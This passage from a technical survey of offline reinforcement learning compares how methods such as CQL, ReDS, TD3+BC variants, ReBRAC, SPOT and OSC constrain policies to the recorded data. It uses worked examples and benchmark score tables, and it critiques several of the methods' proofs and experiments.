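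Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, found a similar conflict in a grid with four rooms. The controller that collected the data took the correct action 10 percent of the time near the start, rising to 100 percent near the goal, and the last room has far fewer records than the first. With α = 5, CQL's policy got out of the first room but failed in the last, while with α = 20 it failed in the first room but chose correctly in the last. A value between 5 and 20 might still work in both rooms.

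### Differential concentrability

To measure this unevenness, Singh and colleagues define the differential concentrability of a policy π as

C_diff(π) = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²].

Here s₁ and s₂ are drawn independently from the states π visits, D(s) is the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy in state s, and μ(s) is that state's share of the records. The formula equals twice the variance of √(D/μ) across the visited states. This variance is large if the policy stays close to the data in some states and departs far from it in others, or departs equally in states with very different amounts of data.

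For example, suppose a hallway and a room are equally common in the data and in the policy's visits, and the divergence D is χ². A policy that copies the data in the hallway and always takes the rare good action in the room has D = 0 in the hallway and D = 19 in the room. The two square roots are 0 and 6.2, and C_diff is 19. If both states were rooms, C_diff would be zero, even though the policy's average divergence from the data would double. C_diff also depends on the policy, so it can differ between policies on the same dataset.

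### The limit on safe improvement

Singh and colleagues use C_diff in a theorem about how much a density constraint can improve on the behaviour policy, even with the best α. Suppose that a user will accept a return at most ζ below the behaviour policy's. Let π_α be the policy that maximises its return in a model built from the data, minus α times its average divergence. With high probability, the improvement is then at most

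the maximum over α of h(α)/(1−γ)²,

counting only values of α for which

[c/(1−γ)²]·√(C_diff(π_α)/n) − [α/(1−γ)]·E[D] ≤ ζ.

Here n is the number of records, c depends on the number of states and actions and the desired confidence, and h decreases as α grows. (The main text puts n outside the square root, but the proof leads to this form.) The first term of the condition accounts for error from limited data. The argument is that if C_diff is large, only a large α satisfies the condition, and a large α allows little improvement. A small α allows more improvement, but the policy might then be much worse than the behaviour policy.

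The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, CQL's χ² divergence and exact optimisation. It also assumes the user has the best α, which nobody can identify from offline data alone. The error term shrinks as n grows, so the theorem mainly concerns limited data. The condition bounds how bad the policy could be, so it limits the improvement this method of proof can certify as safe. A policy that violates the condition may still perform well.

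Two steps in the proof need repair. The first is the claim that the square of the average of √(D/μ) is at least C_diff. In the hallway-and-room example, the average is 3.1 and its square is 9.5, but C_diff is 19. For N equally visited states, the proof's starting inequality guarantees a lower bound of only C_diff/(2(N−1)), which may be tiny in a large environment.

The second relies on α·E[D] rising with α. In the rare-action example, this product falls from 0.119 at α = 0.1 to 0.012 at α = 1 because the divergence shrinks faster than α grows. The conclusion may still hold, since a larger α also reduces C_diff, but the theorem does not give a reliable estimate of how much improvement is lost.

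### How CQL (ReDS) works

A support constraint would suit the maze, because it would allow the correct action in the rooms however common the bad one is. Singh and colleagues approximate one by changing CQL's loss. In the rooms, ordinary CQL's upward push on recorded actions raises the value of the bad action that dominates the data. ReDS, short for "reweighting distribution constraints to support", trains a second policy ρ to find such actions and pushes their values down along with those of the policy's own actions. The critic minimises

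α(½E_π[Q] + ½E_ρ[Q] − E_β[Q]) + ½E_β[(Q − y)²].

The second policy, ρ, clones the recorded actions with weights exp(−A(s,a)/τ), where A is an action's advantage and τ sets how strongly the weights depend on it. AWR uses the same kind of weight without the minus sign. The minus sign makes ρ imitate actions that are common in the data but worse than the current policy's. Each training step updates ρ, then the critic, then the actor, which learns exactly as in CQL.

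In a table, replacing π with the equal mixture of π and ρ in CQL's formula gives

Q(s,a) = y − α[(π(a|s) + ρ(a|s))/(2π_β(a|s)) − 1].

In a hallway, where all the recorded actions are the same, ρ can only match them. The formula then reduces to CQL's with α/2 in place of α, and actions outside the data still lose value without limit. In a room, ρ concentrates on the bad direction and cancels part of the upward push on it, so the policy can more easily choose a better recorded action. The constraint therefore loosens where the data contain bad alternatives, without a separate α for each state.

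The rare-action example shows that ReDS only roughly approximates a support constraint. At α = 0.1, with a policy that takes each action half the time, CQL gives values of 0.10 for the good action and 0.05 for the bad one. With τ = 0.3, ReDS gives 0.60 and 0.02. But CQL with half the α gives 0.55 and 0.02, so most of the gain comes from halving the downward push on π, and ρ contributes little. Under ReDS, always taking the good action still incurs a penalty of 9α, compared with 19α under CQL, and the penalty still grows in proportion as the action becomes rarer. A true support constraint would not penalize an action above its threshold.

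Singh and colleagues note that ReDS becomes CQL at half strength when τ is very large. The code in their appendix would do the same at any τ, because it averages the advantage over the whole batch before computing the weights, giving every action the same weight. This may be a mistake in the code.

### Results on uneven data

In the grid maze, CQL (ReDS) reached the goal 80 percent of the time. Since CQL failed there at every α that Singh and colleagues tried, ρ probably contributes more with a critic that generalises than with a tabular one.

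They also collected new data in D4RL's AntMaze. The "noisy" datasets add random noise to the original behaviour policy's actions, with a variance that depends on the robot's position. The "biased" ones also push the actions in a direction that changes with position. The scores are averages over three seeds:

| AntMaze dataset | CQL (ReDS) | CQL | IQL | BEAR | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 73 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
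| Medium, biased | 74 | 73 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, noisy | 53 | 42 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, biased | 45 | 50 | 41 | 0 | 0 |

ReDS clearly outperforms CQL on the noisy datasets but not on the biased ones, even though the biased data are more like the grid maze. BEAR and EDAC, which uses a large ensemble of critics, scored zero on every dataset. Singh and colleagues class both as support-constrained, so the results are evidence that ReDS is better than CQL on some data, but not that support constraints are better in general.

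For every method, the best checkpoint from training was picked using the simulator. The value of τ for ReDS was also chosen from four options, while CQL kept its settings from the standard AntMaze tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different strength would have helped CQL.

Estimating C_diff is hard with continuous states, so they measured unevenness as the standard deviation of D(s) across the dataset, for a policy trained with CQL. The standard deviation was 18 for the noisy data, 9 for the biased data and only 2 for D4RL's standard "play" and "diverse" sets. This may help explain why CQL does well in the standard medium mazes, though not why TD3+BC fails there.

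The same pattern appears on simulated robot-arm tasks that use camera images. On a bin-sorting task whose data had a standard deviation of 7.9, CQL and ReDS both succeeded about 31 percent of the time. On a harder version, with a standard deviation of 59.6, CQL succeeded 6.1 percent of the time and ReDS 23.1 percent. On a third task, picking up an object and placing it in a tray, the standard deviation was 48.7, and CQL succeeded 6.5 percent of the time and ReDS 15.1 percent. The grasping in the data for this third task is fairly competent, but 85 percent of the placements are biased toward the wrong location.

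ReDS also beat CQL in aggregate on ten Atari games, using data that combined a good policy early in each game with worse, noisier policies later. It performed better at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, and its performance fell less when α increased. But ReDS halves part of the penalty, so it would probably show the same pattern even if ρ did nothing useful.

On six standard D4RL locomotion datasets, ReDS scored a total of 550.3 and CQL scored 523.5. Singh and colleagues call the performance similar and attribute this to the behaviour policies, which were trained with SAC and so act about equally randomly in every state. But 21 points of the 27-point gap come from the medium-replay datasets. These mix data from many policies, so their actions may vary more in some states than in others, even if each policy is equally random in every state.

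### Learning a strength for each state

A more direct remedy is to train a network that outputs a separate constraint strength β(s) for each state. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this for both CQL and TD3+BC. In the TD3+BC version, the actor maximises the normalised Q-value minus β(s)(π(s) − a)². β(s) rises where the distance between the policy's action π(s) and the recorded action a is above a threshold, and falls where it is below. The threshold grows during training, so the constraint starts tight and loosens.

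This rule could do the opposite of what the maze requires. The average squared distance includes the variance of the recorded actions, which the policy cannot reduce. In a room with widely varied actions, β(s) may therefore keep rising whatever the policy does. Luo and colleagues found that adaptive strengths alone performed poorly on low-quality data because they pulled the policy toward bad actions as well as good ones, so the researchers applied the constraint only to trajectories with high returns. For datasets with a wide range of quality, they instead applied it only to individual actions with an estimated advantage above zero.

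With both changes, TD3+BC's total score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets rose from 1,000.8 to 1,116.7, and CQL's rose from 1,030.4 to 1,139.1. Hopper medium and medium-replay account for 78 points of TD3+BC's 116-point gain, while the three expert datasets together add less than one point. When Luo and colleagues kept the selection of good actions but replaced the learned strengths with a fixed one, performance fell. This result supports adapting the strength, but the learned strengths also change over time, so the test does not isolate the benefit of varying them between states.

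*BEE* (2026) learns a constraint multiplier that varies by state, for a robot that trains on human corrections while it continues to collect data. The multiplier stayed near zero in states where the policy already agreed with the corrected action and was large in states where the constraint was active. A single multiplier for all states would have had to average these values.

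## Does a weaker penalty or a better reference policy solve the problem?

Learning a strength for each state adds a network and new settings of its own. Simpler remedies keep one density constraint for the whole dataset and change either its strength or the policy that it refers to. Most of them start from TD3+BC, whose objective can be written as

Q(s,π(s)) − w(π(s) − a)²,

with Q divided by its mean absolute value. The cloning weight w is the inverse of TD3+BC's α, so the original α = 2.5 corresponds to w = 0.4, and a larger w means a stronger constraint.

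### Weakening the constraint after training

*Improving TD3-BC* (Beeson and Montana, 2022) argues that the critic needs a strong constraint mainly while it is learning. The method trains TD3+BC as usual for a million steps, then freezes the critic, cuts w from 0.4 to 0.08 and trains the actor alone for another 250,000 steps. Where Q is roughly linear in the action, the actor can then move five times as far from the mean recorded action. In the rare-action example, the rise in value needed to reach the good action falls from 76 to 15 percent of mean|Q|.

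Total scores across the three D4RL robots rose from 188 to 245 on the medium datasets and from 182 to 237 on medium-replay. Hopper accounts for 89 points of the combined 111-point gain. Scores on expert data hardly changed.

The order of the two phases matters. When Beeson and Montana trained with the weak constraint from the start, the score fell to 14.8 on Hopper medium, 5.0 on Walker2d medium and 2.9 on Hopper expert. Training this way still worked on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data, and the score on Hopper medium-replay was still 90.6. Freezing the critic in the second phase also helped on Walker2d medium, where the score was 89.1 with a frozen critic and only 48.8 when they kept training it. But a frozen critic estimates the return of the original constrained policy, so the second phase can improve on that policy only once.

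The same cut lowered scores on mixtures of medium and expert data, from 91.5 to 63.0 on HalfCheetah and from 101.6 to 69.3 on Hopper. Beeson and Montana had chosen the fivefold cut using Hopper medium and Hopper expert. After seeing poor results on these two mixtures and on HalfCheetah expert, they left w at 0.4 for all three. They acknowledge that such tuning is unrealistic when a user can't test policies in the environment.

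### ReBRAC's two penalties

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a squared-distance penalty in both of the places where BRAC can put its KL. In their method, ReBRAC, the actor's objective is the one above with weight β₁, and the critic's target is

y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − β₂(a′ − â′)²],

where a′ is the policy's next action and â′ the recorded one. BRAC's value penalty uses the same weight in both places, while ReBRAC sets β₁ and β₂ separately. ReBRAC also has three hidden layers instead of TD3+BC's two, and layer normalisation in the critic, which rescales the activations between layers. It uses larger training batches on the locomotion tasks and a discount factor of 0.999 in AntMaze.

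Tarasov and colleagues chose the weights for each dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator. They used four random seeds for the choice and ten new ones for the reported scores, and tuned TD3+BC's single weight in the same way. These are the cloning weights they chose for the actor:

| Dataset | TD3+BC: HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | ReBRAC: HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
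| Random | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Medium-replay | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Medium-expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Expert | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC's best weight is 400 times as large for expert data as for random data. The tuned version scores 30.9 on the random dataset, compared with a published score of 11.0 at the default weight. Tarasov and colleagues tried five weights in their own code, and the average score was only 14.6, so the strength of the constraint probably explains most of TD3+BC's 20-point loss on the random dataset.

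The pattern is less consistent on the other robots. TD3+BC's best weight for Walker2d is highest on medium data, and the best β₂ shows no clear relation to data quality on any robot. The weight hardly matters on Hopper's random data, where ReBRAC scored 7.5 on average across all the settings and about 8.5 with the best one, although other methods reach 31.

In Tarasov and colleagues' code, TD3+BC averaged 63.4 on D4RL's locomotion data with default settings and 71.8 after tuning, while ReBRAC averaged 80.6. Tuning one hyperparameter therefore closed about half the gap. Removing ReBRAC's critic penalty raised its average slightly, to 81.1, and using one weight for both penalties lowered it only to 79.8, so most of the remaining gap must come from ReBRAC's other changes.

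Of the changes to the networks and training, layer normalisation had the largest effect, and ReBRAC averaged 59.2 without it. Tarasov and colleagues cite evidence that layer normalisation prevents the critic's values from extrapolating catastrophically, which the density constraint is also meant to do. This may be why ReBRAC scored 102.0 on Hopper medium with a weight of 0.01 throughout training, while Beeson and Montana's TD3+BC collapsed at 0.08.

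Even with tuned weights, ReBRAC performs relatively poorly on some low-quality data. On V-D4RL, a benchmark where observations are camera images instead of joint positions, it scored 15.9 on the random dataset for a walker and 12.9 on the one for a cheetah. Offline DV2, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, scored 28.7 and 31.7. ReBRAC did better on the medium datasets, scoring 52.5 to Offline DV2's 34.1 for the walker and 59.0 to 17.2 for the cheetah. The two methods have little in common, so the comparison can't show how much of ReBRAC's deficit on random data comes from the constraint.

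### What fixed AntMaze

ReBRAC averages 76.8 on the six AntMaze datasets and tuned TD3+BC 28.7. To find the cause, Tarasov and colleagues removed ReBRAC's changes one at a time and also added them individually to TD3+BC, with four seeds:

| Version | Average AntMaze score |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 75.3 |
| Without layer normalisation | 0.0 |
| With two hidden layers | 18.1 |
| With γ = 0.99 | 21.0 |
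| Without the actor's penalty | 0.1 |
| Without the critic's penalty | 72.2 |
| With one weight for both penalties | 76.9 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 27.9 |
| TD3+BC with layer normalisation | 35.6 |
| TD3+BC with a third hidden layer | 44.1 |
| TD3+BC with γ = 0.999 | 17.5 |

The improvement comes from combining layer normalisation, the third layer and the higher discount factor, since none is enough alone. Separating the two penalties adds no measurable improvement. The discount factor matters because an AntMaze episode can last 1,000 steps, with the only reward at the end. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.00004 of its value at γ = 0.99 and 0.37 at γ = 0.999.

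CQL's scores already suggested that a density constraint doesn't explain TD3+BC's failure in the medium mazes, and ReBRAC's scores suggest the same for the large ones. ReBRAC penalises the actor in the same way as TD3+BC, with a similar weight, and fails without that penalty. In the large mazes, ReBRAC scores 60.4 and 54.4 with a weight of 0.002, while TD3+BC scores 0 with a weight of 0.003. However, ReBRAC's results there are unreliable, with standard deviations of about 25 points over ten seeds.

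### Giving better data more weight

Another approach is to keep the penalty's strength the same but change the reference policy. Liu and colleagues show in *SelfBC* that if each recorded action has a weight ω(s,a), the cloning term pulls toward the average action under a new reference policy proportional to π_β(a|s)·ω(s,a). In the rare-action example, giving the good records 19 times the weight of the bad ones makes the two actions equally common in the reference policy and moves its mean from −0.45 to 0.

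A simple scheme weights each trajectory by exp(return / temperature). In the example, this gives the 19-to-1 ratio at a temperature of 0.34. A reverse-KL penalty with α = 0.34 reweights the data in the same way.

Trajectory weights can mislead when episodes start from different states, because an easy start can produce a high return from ordinary actions. Hong and colleagues, who built the 72 imbalanced datasets, instead learn a weight for each transition. They choose weights that raise the average reward of the reweighted data. Penalties keep the reweighted data close to the original dataset and consistent with how states follow one another.

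Liu and colleagues list an average score of 76.8 on the medium and medium-replay datasets for wPC, which adds weighted cloning to TD3+BC, and 63.1 for TD3+BC alone. The risk of drifting from the data is low because the reference still consists of recorded actions. However, weighting reduces the effective size of the dataset. With 19-to-1 weights, 1,000 records of the rare-action state provide about as much statistical information as 190 equally weighted ones.

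### Letting the reference policy move

The experiment in which Hu and colleagues constrained TD3 to clones of good, middling and bad trajectories led them to look for a reference that improves during training. In the tabular version of their method, each iteration estimates the value of the current policy π_t and then finds the policy π that maximises

E_π[Q^t(s,a)] − τ·KL(π‖π_t),

where Q^t is the value function of π_t. The next iteration uses the result as its reference, and π_0 is the behaviour policy.

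In the rare-action example with τ = 1, the good action's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.125 after one iteration, then to 0.28, 0.51, 0.74 and 0.89 over the next four. A single step with τ = 0.2 also gives 0.89. If the values stay the same, t steps at strength τ are equivalent to one step at τ/t, so moving the reference amounts to weakening the penalty gradually. In tasks with many decisions, the method also re-estimates the values after each step.

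An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. Hu and colleagues prove that, in the tabular case with exact values, the policy converges to the best one that uses only recorded actions. After t iterations, its gap from that best policy is at most √(2 log|A|/t)/(1−γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. This bound shrinks slowly, and with four actions and γ = 0.99 it takes about 280 million iterations to fall to 1. In two small gridworlds, however, the method reached the best policy limited to recorded actions at the various settings of τ they tried.

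Neural networks lose this protection. Each imperfect update can put some probability on actions outside the data, and the next reference inherits it. Hu and colleagues found the plain method unstable and added a second penalty that ties the policy to the dataset. With squared distances, let u be the share of the penalty on the moving reference and 1 − u the share on the data. If training settles, the policy and its reference coincide, so only the data penalty remains. The policy then satisfies

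π(s) = ā + [λ/(2(1−u))]·∂Q/∂a,

where ā is the mean recorded action and λ is TD3+BC's weight on Q. This is the same policy that TD3+BC would reach with its cloning weight multiplied by 1 − u. At u = 0.8, it matches Beeson and Montana's fivefold cut, although the critic keeps learning along the way.

SelfBC has no such tie to the data. It starts from a policy pretrained under a fixed constraint, then replaces the recorded action in the cloning term with the output of a reference network. After each actor update, the reference's parameters θ̃ move a small fraction ρ toward the actor's parameters θ:

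θ̃ ← ρθ + (1−ρ)θ̃.

This penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. The policy settles only where ∂Q/∂a is zero or at the edge of the action range, whether or not the data cover that action.

Liu and colleagues measured this drift using update rates ρ from 0.005 down to 0.000005. If the actor were fixed, the reference would move halfway to it in about 140 updates at the fastest rate and 140,000 at the slowest. Faster rates made the squared distance from the recorded actions grow faster, and scores dropped once that distance became too large. Rates that were too slow delayed learning.

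The reference also provably improves almost monotonically, but the bound contains an error term proportional to the reference's divergence from the behaviour policy. The proof treats this term as constant during one update, but it grows over many updates, so the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the data.

SelfBC averages 83.2 on the medium and medium-replay datasets. CPI-RE, a variant of Hu and colleagues' method that trains two policies and uses the one with the higher estimated value as the reference, averages 83.8. SelfBC gains much less on better data, and on Hopper medium-expert it scores slightly below TD3+BC (97.2 against 98.0). Its settings also depend on knowing the data's quality, because Liu and colleagues used α = 1 on the expert and medium-expert datasets and α = 2.5 on the others.

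### Replacing poor recorded actions

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (PAR) changes the cloning target one record at a time. From halfway through training, the target can be either the recorded action a or the action â from a slowly updated copy of the actor. PAR computes the direction in which Q rises most steeply at the actor's current action, and replaces a with â if moving toward â agrees better with that direction. In the rare-action example, if PAR replaced the target for every bad record, only the good records would still pull the actor toward the data.

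Replaced targets carry the weight

exp(−|Q(s,â) − V(s)| / (τσ(s))),

where V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions, σ(s) their standard deviation and τ a temperature. The weight is meant to guard against actions outside the data, but it falls whenever the value of â is unusual, so it treats a truly good rare action like an overestimated one. In the example, V is 0.05 and σ is 0.22, which gives the good action a weight of only 0.013 at τ = 1. A small weight doesn't return the actor to the data, either. It removes most of the cloning penalty for that record, leaving the actor free to follow Q.

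PAR nevertheless raised TD3+BC's average over nine locomotion datasets from 75.3 to 87.7. Dropping the conflicting cloning targets without replacing them gave 78.7, and replacing them without the weight gave 74.3, with severe losses on medium-expert data. In AntMaze, PAR raised TD3+BC's average only from 0.2 to 2.0, which fits the evidence from ReBRAC that the main problem there has a different cause. Using PAR also requires knowing the type of data, because the researchers set τ to 0.3 for medium-expert, 0.5 for medium and 1 for medium-replay data.

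### Interpolating between kinds of constraint

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, let training adjust the form of the constraint as well as its strength. The policy maximises its expected value plus an entropy bonus with weight α. Its actions must also be likely enough under the behaviour policy: the average of log π_β(a|s) over the policy's actions, across the states in the dataset, has to be at least ε. If λ is the Lagrange multiplier for this condition, the best policy is

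π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α)·π_β(a|s)^(λ/α).

At λ = α, this is the best policy under BRAC's reverse-KL penalty. At λ = 0, the behaviour policy's probabilities no longer affect the policy, but the method still stays within the data's support in principle because it trains the actor only on reweighted recorded actions. When λ is very large, the behaviour policy's probabilities outweigh the values, which Han and colleagues describe as weighted behaviour cloning. In the rare-action example with α = 0.2, the good action's probability is 0.993 at λ = 0, 0.887 at λ = 0.2 and 0.29 at λ = 0.4. As λ grows further, the probability falls below the action's 5 percent share of the data, so a very large λ exaggerates common actions instead of copying the data exactly.

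The algorithm, ACPO, fits a model of π_β and then updates λ alongside the policy:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(E[log π_β(a|s)] − ε)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the policy's actions are too unlikely under the behaviour model and falls when they are more likely than necessary. In practice it often rose early in training and then declined, much like Beeson and Montana's schedule. On the six datasets that Han and colleagues used for this test, ACPO beat versions that held λ at 0, α or 100.

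The automatic choice of λ depends on ε, which the researchers set by hand to −5 for Hopper, −0.7 for Walker2d and −0.2 for HalfCheetah. In the rare-action example, a limit of −5 would never restrict the policy, while −0.7 would cap the good action's probability at 0.22. Using one limit for all of a robot's datasets takes less tuning than using a separate weight for each, but someone still has to find that limit.

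ACPO also performed well on NeoRL2, a benchmark based on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, where the data are limited. Its scores over seven tasks total 512.2, compared with 448.6 for TD3+BC and 426.2 for the data. But on one task, SafetyHalfCheetah, it scored 67.1, below the data's 73.6.

The remedies produce surprisingly similar results on D4RL's poorer locomotion data. These are the sums of each method's medium and medium-replay scores:

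| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, published | 92.9 | 120.2 | 165.5 |
| TD3+BC, tuned weight | 99.7 | 116.0 | 145.7 |
| Beeson and Montana | 104.0 | 200.6 | 177.0 |
| ReBRAC | 116.6 | 200.1 | 159.8 |
| CPI-RE | 121.8 | 201.1 | 180.1 |
| SelfBC | 113.3 | 204.6 | 181.1 |
| TD3+BC with PAR | 94.9 | 203.2 | 173.1 |
| ACPO | 100.0 | 198.5 | 181.6 |

All six remedies score about 100 on each Hopper dataset, and Hopper accounts for 65 to 90 percent of their gains over the published TD3+BC results. A density constraint doesn't necessarily prevent good performance on this data, but tuning a constant weight in TD3+BC was not enough to achieve that performance. Because such different changes have nearly the same effect, the scores don't show which mechanism matters. Several of the methods, however, train the critic under a strong constraint and loosen the actor's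 constraint later.

### Choosing the strength without trials

All of these methods leave a setting that someone has to choose, and the researchers chose it with the help of the simulator. Tarasov and colleagues estimated how much such trials are worth. They computed the best score a user could expect after running n policies, each trained with randomly chosen settings from their search:

| Policies tried | Locomotion: TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | AntMaze: TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
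|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 6.9 | 29.8 | 67.9 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 10.7 | 38.0 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 74.8 | 15.5 | 48.7 | 78.3 |
| 10 | – | 73.6 | 75.6 | – | 53.2 | 79.9 |

A user who can run only one policy would do better with IQL than with ReBRAC on the locomotion tasks. ReBRAC's first result in AntMaze is strong partly because the search covered only weights from 0.0005 to 0.003, a range that someone facing a new task would not know to choose.

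Weakening the constraint because the data look poor is risky, since a wrong weight can greatly lower the score on good data. On Hopper expert, ReBRAC's expected score is 58.3 with one randomly chosen setting and 98.7 with the best of five. On HalfCheetah random, the scores are 17.6 and 27.0.

Even trials in the simulator can mislead when results vary between seeds. For TD3+BC on Hopper medium-replay, the expected best score among five policies was 76.5 on the seeds used for tuning, but the chosen weight gave an average of only 55.1 on the ten new seeds.

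Wu and colleagues found in their work on BRAC that learned Q-values were a poor guide to performance, so the critic's predictions are not a reliable substitute for trials. A weaker constraint raises the predicted value whether the actor finds better actions or overestimated ones. If the critic's target includes a penalty, reducing the penalty also raises the predictions directly, so predictions made at different penalty strengths aren't comparable.

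Reweighting recorded episodes to match the new policy avoids the need for a critic, but it soon runs out of matching data. In the rare-action example, 5 percent of the records match a policy that always takes the good action. If each episode contained ten such choices, only about one episode in 10 trillion would match on all ten.

The initial choice of penalty matters less if the agent can interact with the environment after offline training. Beeson and Montana continued training online for 250,000 steps while halving the cloning weight. On Hopper medium-replay, the score of ordinary TD3+BC rose from 55.2 to 102.8, and the score of the policy they had already refined offline rose from 100.5 to 103.4.

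## Do support, sample and neighbourhood constraints do better on poor data?

Most of the remedies above still penalise an action for being rare in the data. Support, sample and neighbourhood constraints instead define a set of allowed actions, C(s), in each state, and how often an action occurs makes no difference once it is in the set. Mao and colleagues write the critic's target for all of them as

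y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over the actions a′ in C(s′).

| Constraint | Actions in C(s) |
|---|---|
| Support | Every a with π_β(a\|s) > ε |
| Sample | Every a that the dataset records in s |
| Neighbourhood | Every action within distance ε of one that the dataset records in s |

The rare-action example has no next state, so the set must apply to the policy's own choice. With a support threshold below 0.05, both actions are in the set, so the policy can always take the good one and earn 1. With a threshold of 0.05 or more, only the bad action remains and the policy earns 0, less than the behaviour policy's 0.05.

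A sample constraint allows any action that appears in the dataset at least once, so it needs no threshold. A dataset of a thousand records will almost certainly include the good action if that action's share is 5 percent, but has only a 39 percent chance of including it if the share is 0.05 percent. A neighbourhood constraint also allows actions within a set radius of the recorded ones. If the dataset contains the actions −0.5 and +0.5, a radius of 0.1 allows everything from −0.6 to −0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.6.

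Practical algorithms only approximate these sets, and frequency often re-enters through the approximation.

### SPOT's penalty on unlikely actions

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built SPOT by adding a support penalty to TD3. Ideally, the density of the policy's action under π_β would exceed ε in every state, but continuous tasks have infinitely many states. They therefore require only that the average log-density across the dataset's states be high enough, and turn this requirement into a penalty. The actor maximises

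Q(s,π(s)) + λ log π_β(π(s)|s),

with Q divided by its mean absolute value, as in TD3+BC. A larger λ means a stronger constraint. A conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which SPOT trains on the data beforehand, supplies a lower bound on log π_β, much as in BRAC+.

SPOT's penalty is reverse KL without the log π term. In the rare-action example, the good action scores 1 + λ ln 0.05 and the bad one scores λ ln 0.95, so SPOT's policy always takes the good action if λ is below 0.34 and always takes the bad one if λ is above it. BRAC's policy takes the good action more than half the time, but not always, when α is below the same value. SPOT's threshold still depends on how often the good action appears in the data, and falls to 0.13 if that action's share falls to 0.0005.

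SPOT can even coincide with a density constraint. If the recorded actions in a state form one Gaussian cluster with mean ā and variance σ², and Q is roughly a straight line, SPOT's policy chooses

ā + (σ²/λ)·∂Q/∂a.

This is the mean of BRAC's policy with λ in place of α. SPOT differs more when the data contain several clusters, because its VAE can represent them separately.

Wu and colleagues compared SPOT with TD3+BC, BEAR and three other methods at a range of constraint strengths. They measured strength as the 5th percentile, across the dataset, of the log-density of the policy's actions. At any given strength, SPOT performed at least as well as the best of the others. This measure favours SPOT somewhat, because SPOT's penalty controls nearly the same quantity.

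### Removing the preference for common actions

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that both BRAC and SPOT are too conservative because they pull the policy harder toward common actions. They demonstrate this in a grid where the agent can only move right or down. One zigzag path leads to the goal, and any step off it ends the episode. The behaviour policy becomes less likely to take the correct step as it nears the goal, and BRAC's learned policy showed the same decline. SPOT did well where the correct step was fairly common but failed where it was rare, as the all-or-nothing calculation predicts.

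Their method, Only Support Constraint (OSC), replaces SPOT's sliding penalty with a fixed bonus for staying inside the support. The actor maximises the average over its own actions of

Q(s,a) + λ·1[π_β(a|s) > ε],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the rare-action example with ε below 0.05, both actions earn the same bonus, so the policy takes the good one whatever λ is.

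A step function has no useful slope for training, so OSC uses a steep sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. It also replaces −log π_β with the training loss of a diffusion model that imitates the data, so the threshold becomes a cutoff on that loss. This cutoff is harder to choose than a probability such as 0.05. The sigmoid is almost flat far from the cutoff, so it barely corrects an actor whose actions are well outside the support.

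On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, OSC totals 818.2 and SPOT 773.0. Of the 45-point difference, 25 points come from the medium datasets, 16 from medium-expert and only 5 from medium-replay. If freedom to choose rare actions caused the gain, one would expect much of it to come from the three medium-replay datasets, because their data is mixed. However, SPOT already scores 100.2 on Hopper medium-replay, which left little room for improvement there. BDPO, which uses a reverse-KL penalty, scored higher than both.

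The in-sample softmax removes frequency in a different way. As Han and colleagues describe it in their work on ACPO, the method clones recorded actions with weights

exp(A(s,a)/α) / π_β(a|s),

where A is the action's advantage. An action that makes up 5 percent of the records gets 20 times the weight it would otherwise have, which cancels its rarity. The result is the policy that ACPO reaches at λ = 0, where only the values of the recorded actions matter.

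Goo and Niekum (2022) prove in *Know Your Boundaries* that, in a method that also rewards entropy, subtracting a penalty p(s,a) from Q is equivalent to a reverse-KL penalty toward a reference policy proportional to exp(−p(s,a)). A support constraint has a penalty of zero inside the support and infinity outside, so its reference policy is uniform over the supported actions. In this setting, a support constraint is a density constraint with a better reference policy, one that treats rare and common actions alike.

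### When the density estimate is wrong

All these methods need an estimate of π_β, and a support constraint can fail badly if the estimate is poor. In the obstacle example, a single Gaussian assigns higher density to the collision course than to either real route, so any threshold that admits both routes also admits the collision course.

An error in the density estimate can also exclude a good action. Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the model estimates the rare good action's density at 0.03 instead of 0.05. The action then gets no bonus under OSC, and with λ = 2 the policy always takes the bad action. Under SPOT with λ = 0.2, the same error only lowers the good action's score from 0.40 to 0.30, still well above the bad action's −0.01. SPOT tolerates the error better because its penalty changes gradually with the estimated density, though this also makes it more conservative.

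Experiments support this trade-off. OSC performed poorly in many tasks when Gao and colleagues gave it a VAE instead of a diffusion model. SPOT's penalty performed better in most tasks with the diffusion model, but OSC with the same model did better still. Gao and colleagues also varied the threshold on Walker2d medium and found that a moderate setting worked best. A loose threshold admitted actions whose values the critic could not estimate well, and a strict one excluded good actions.

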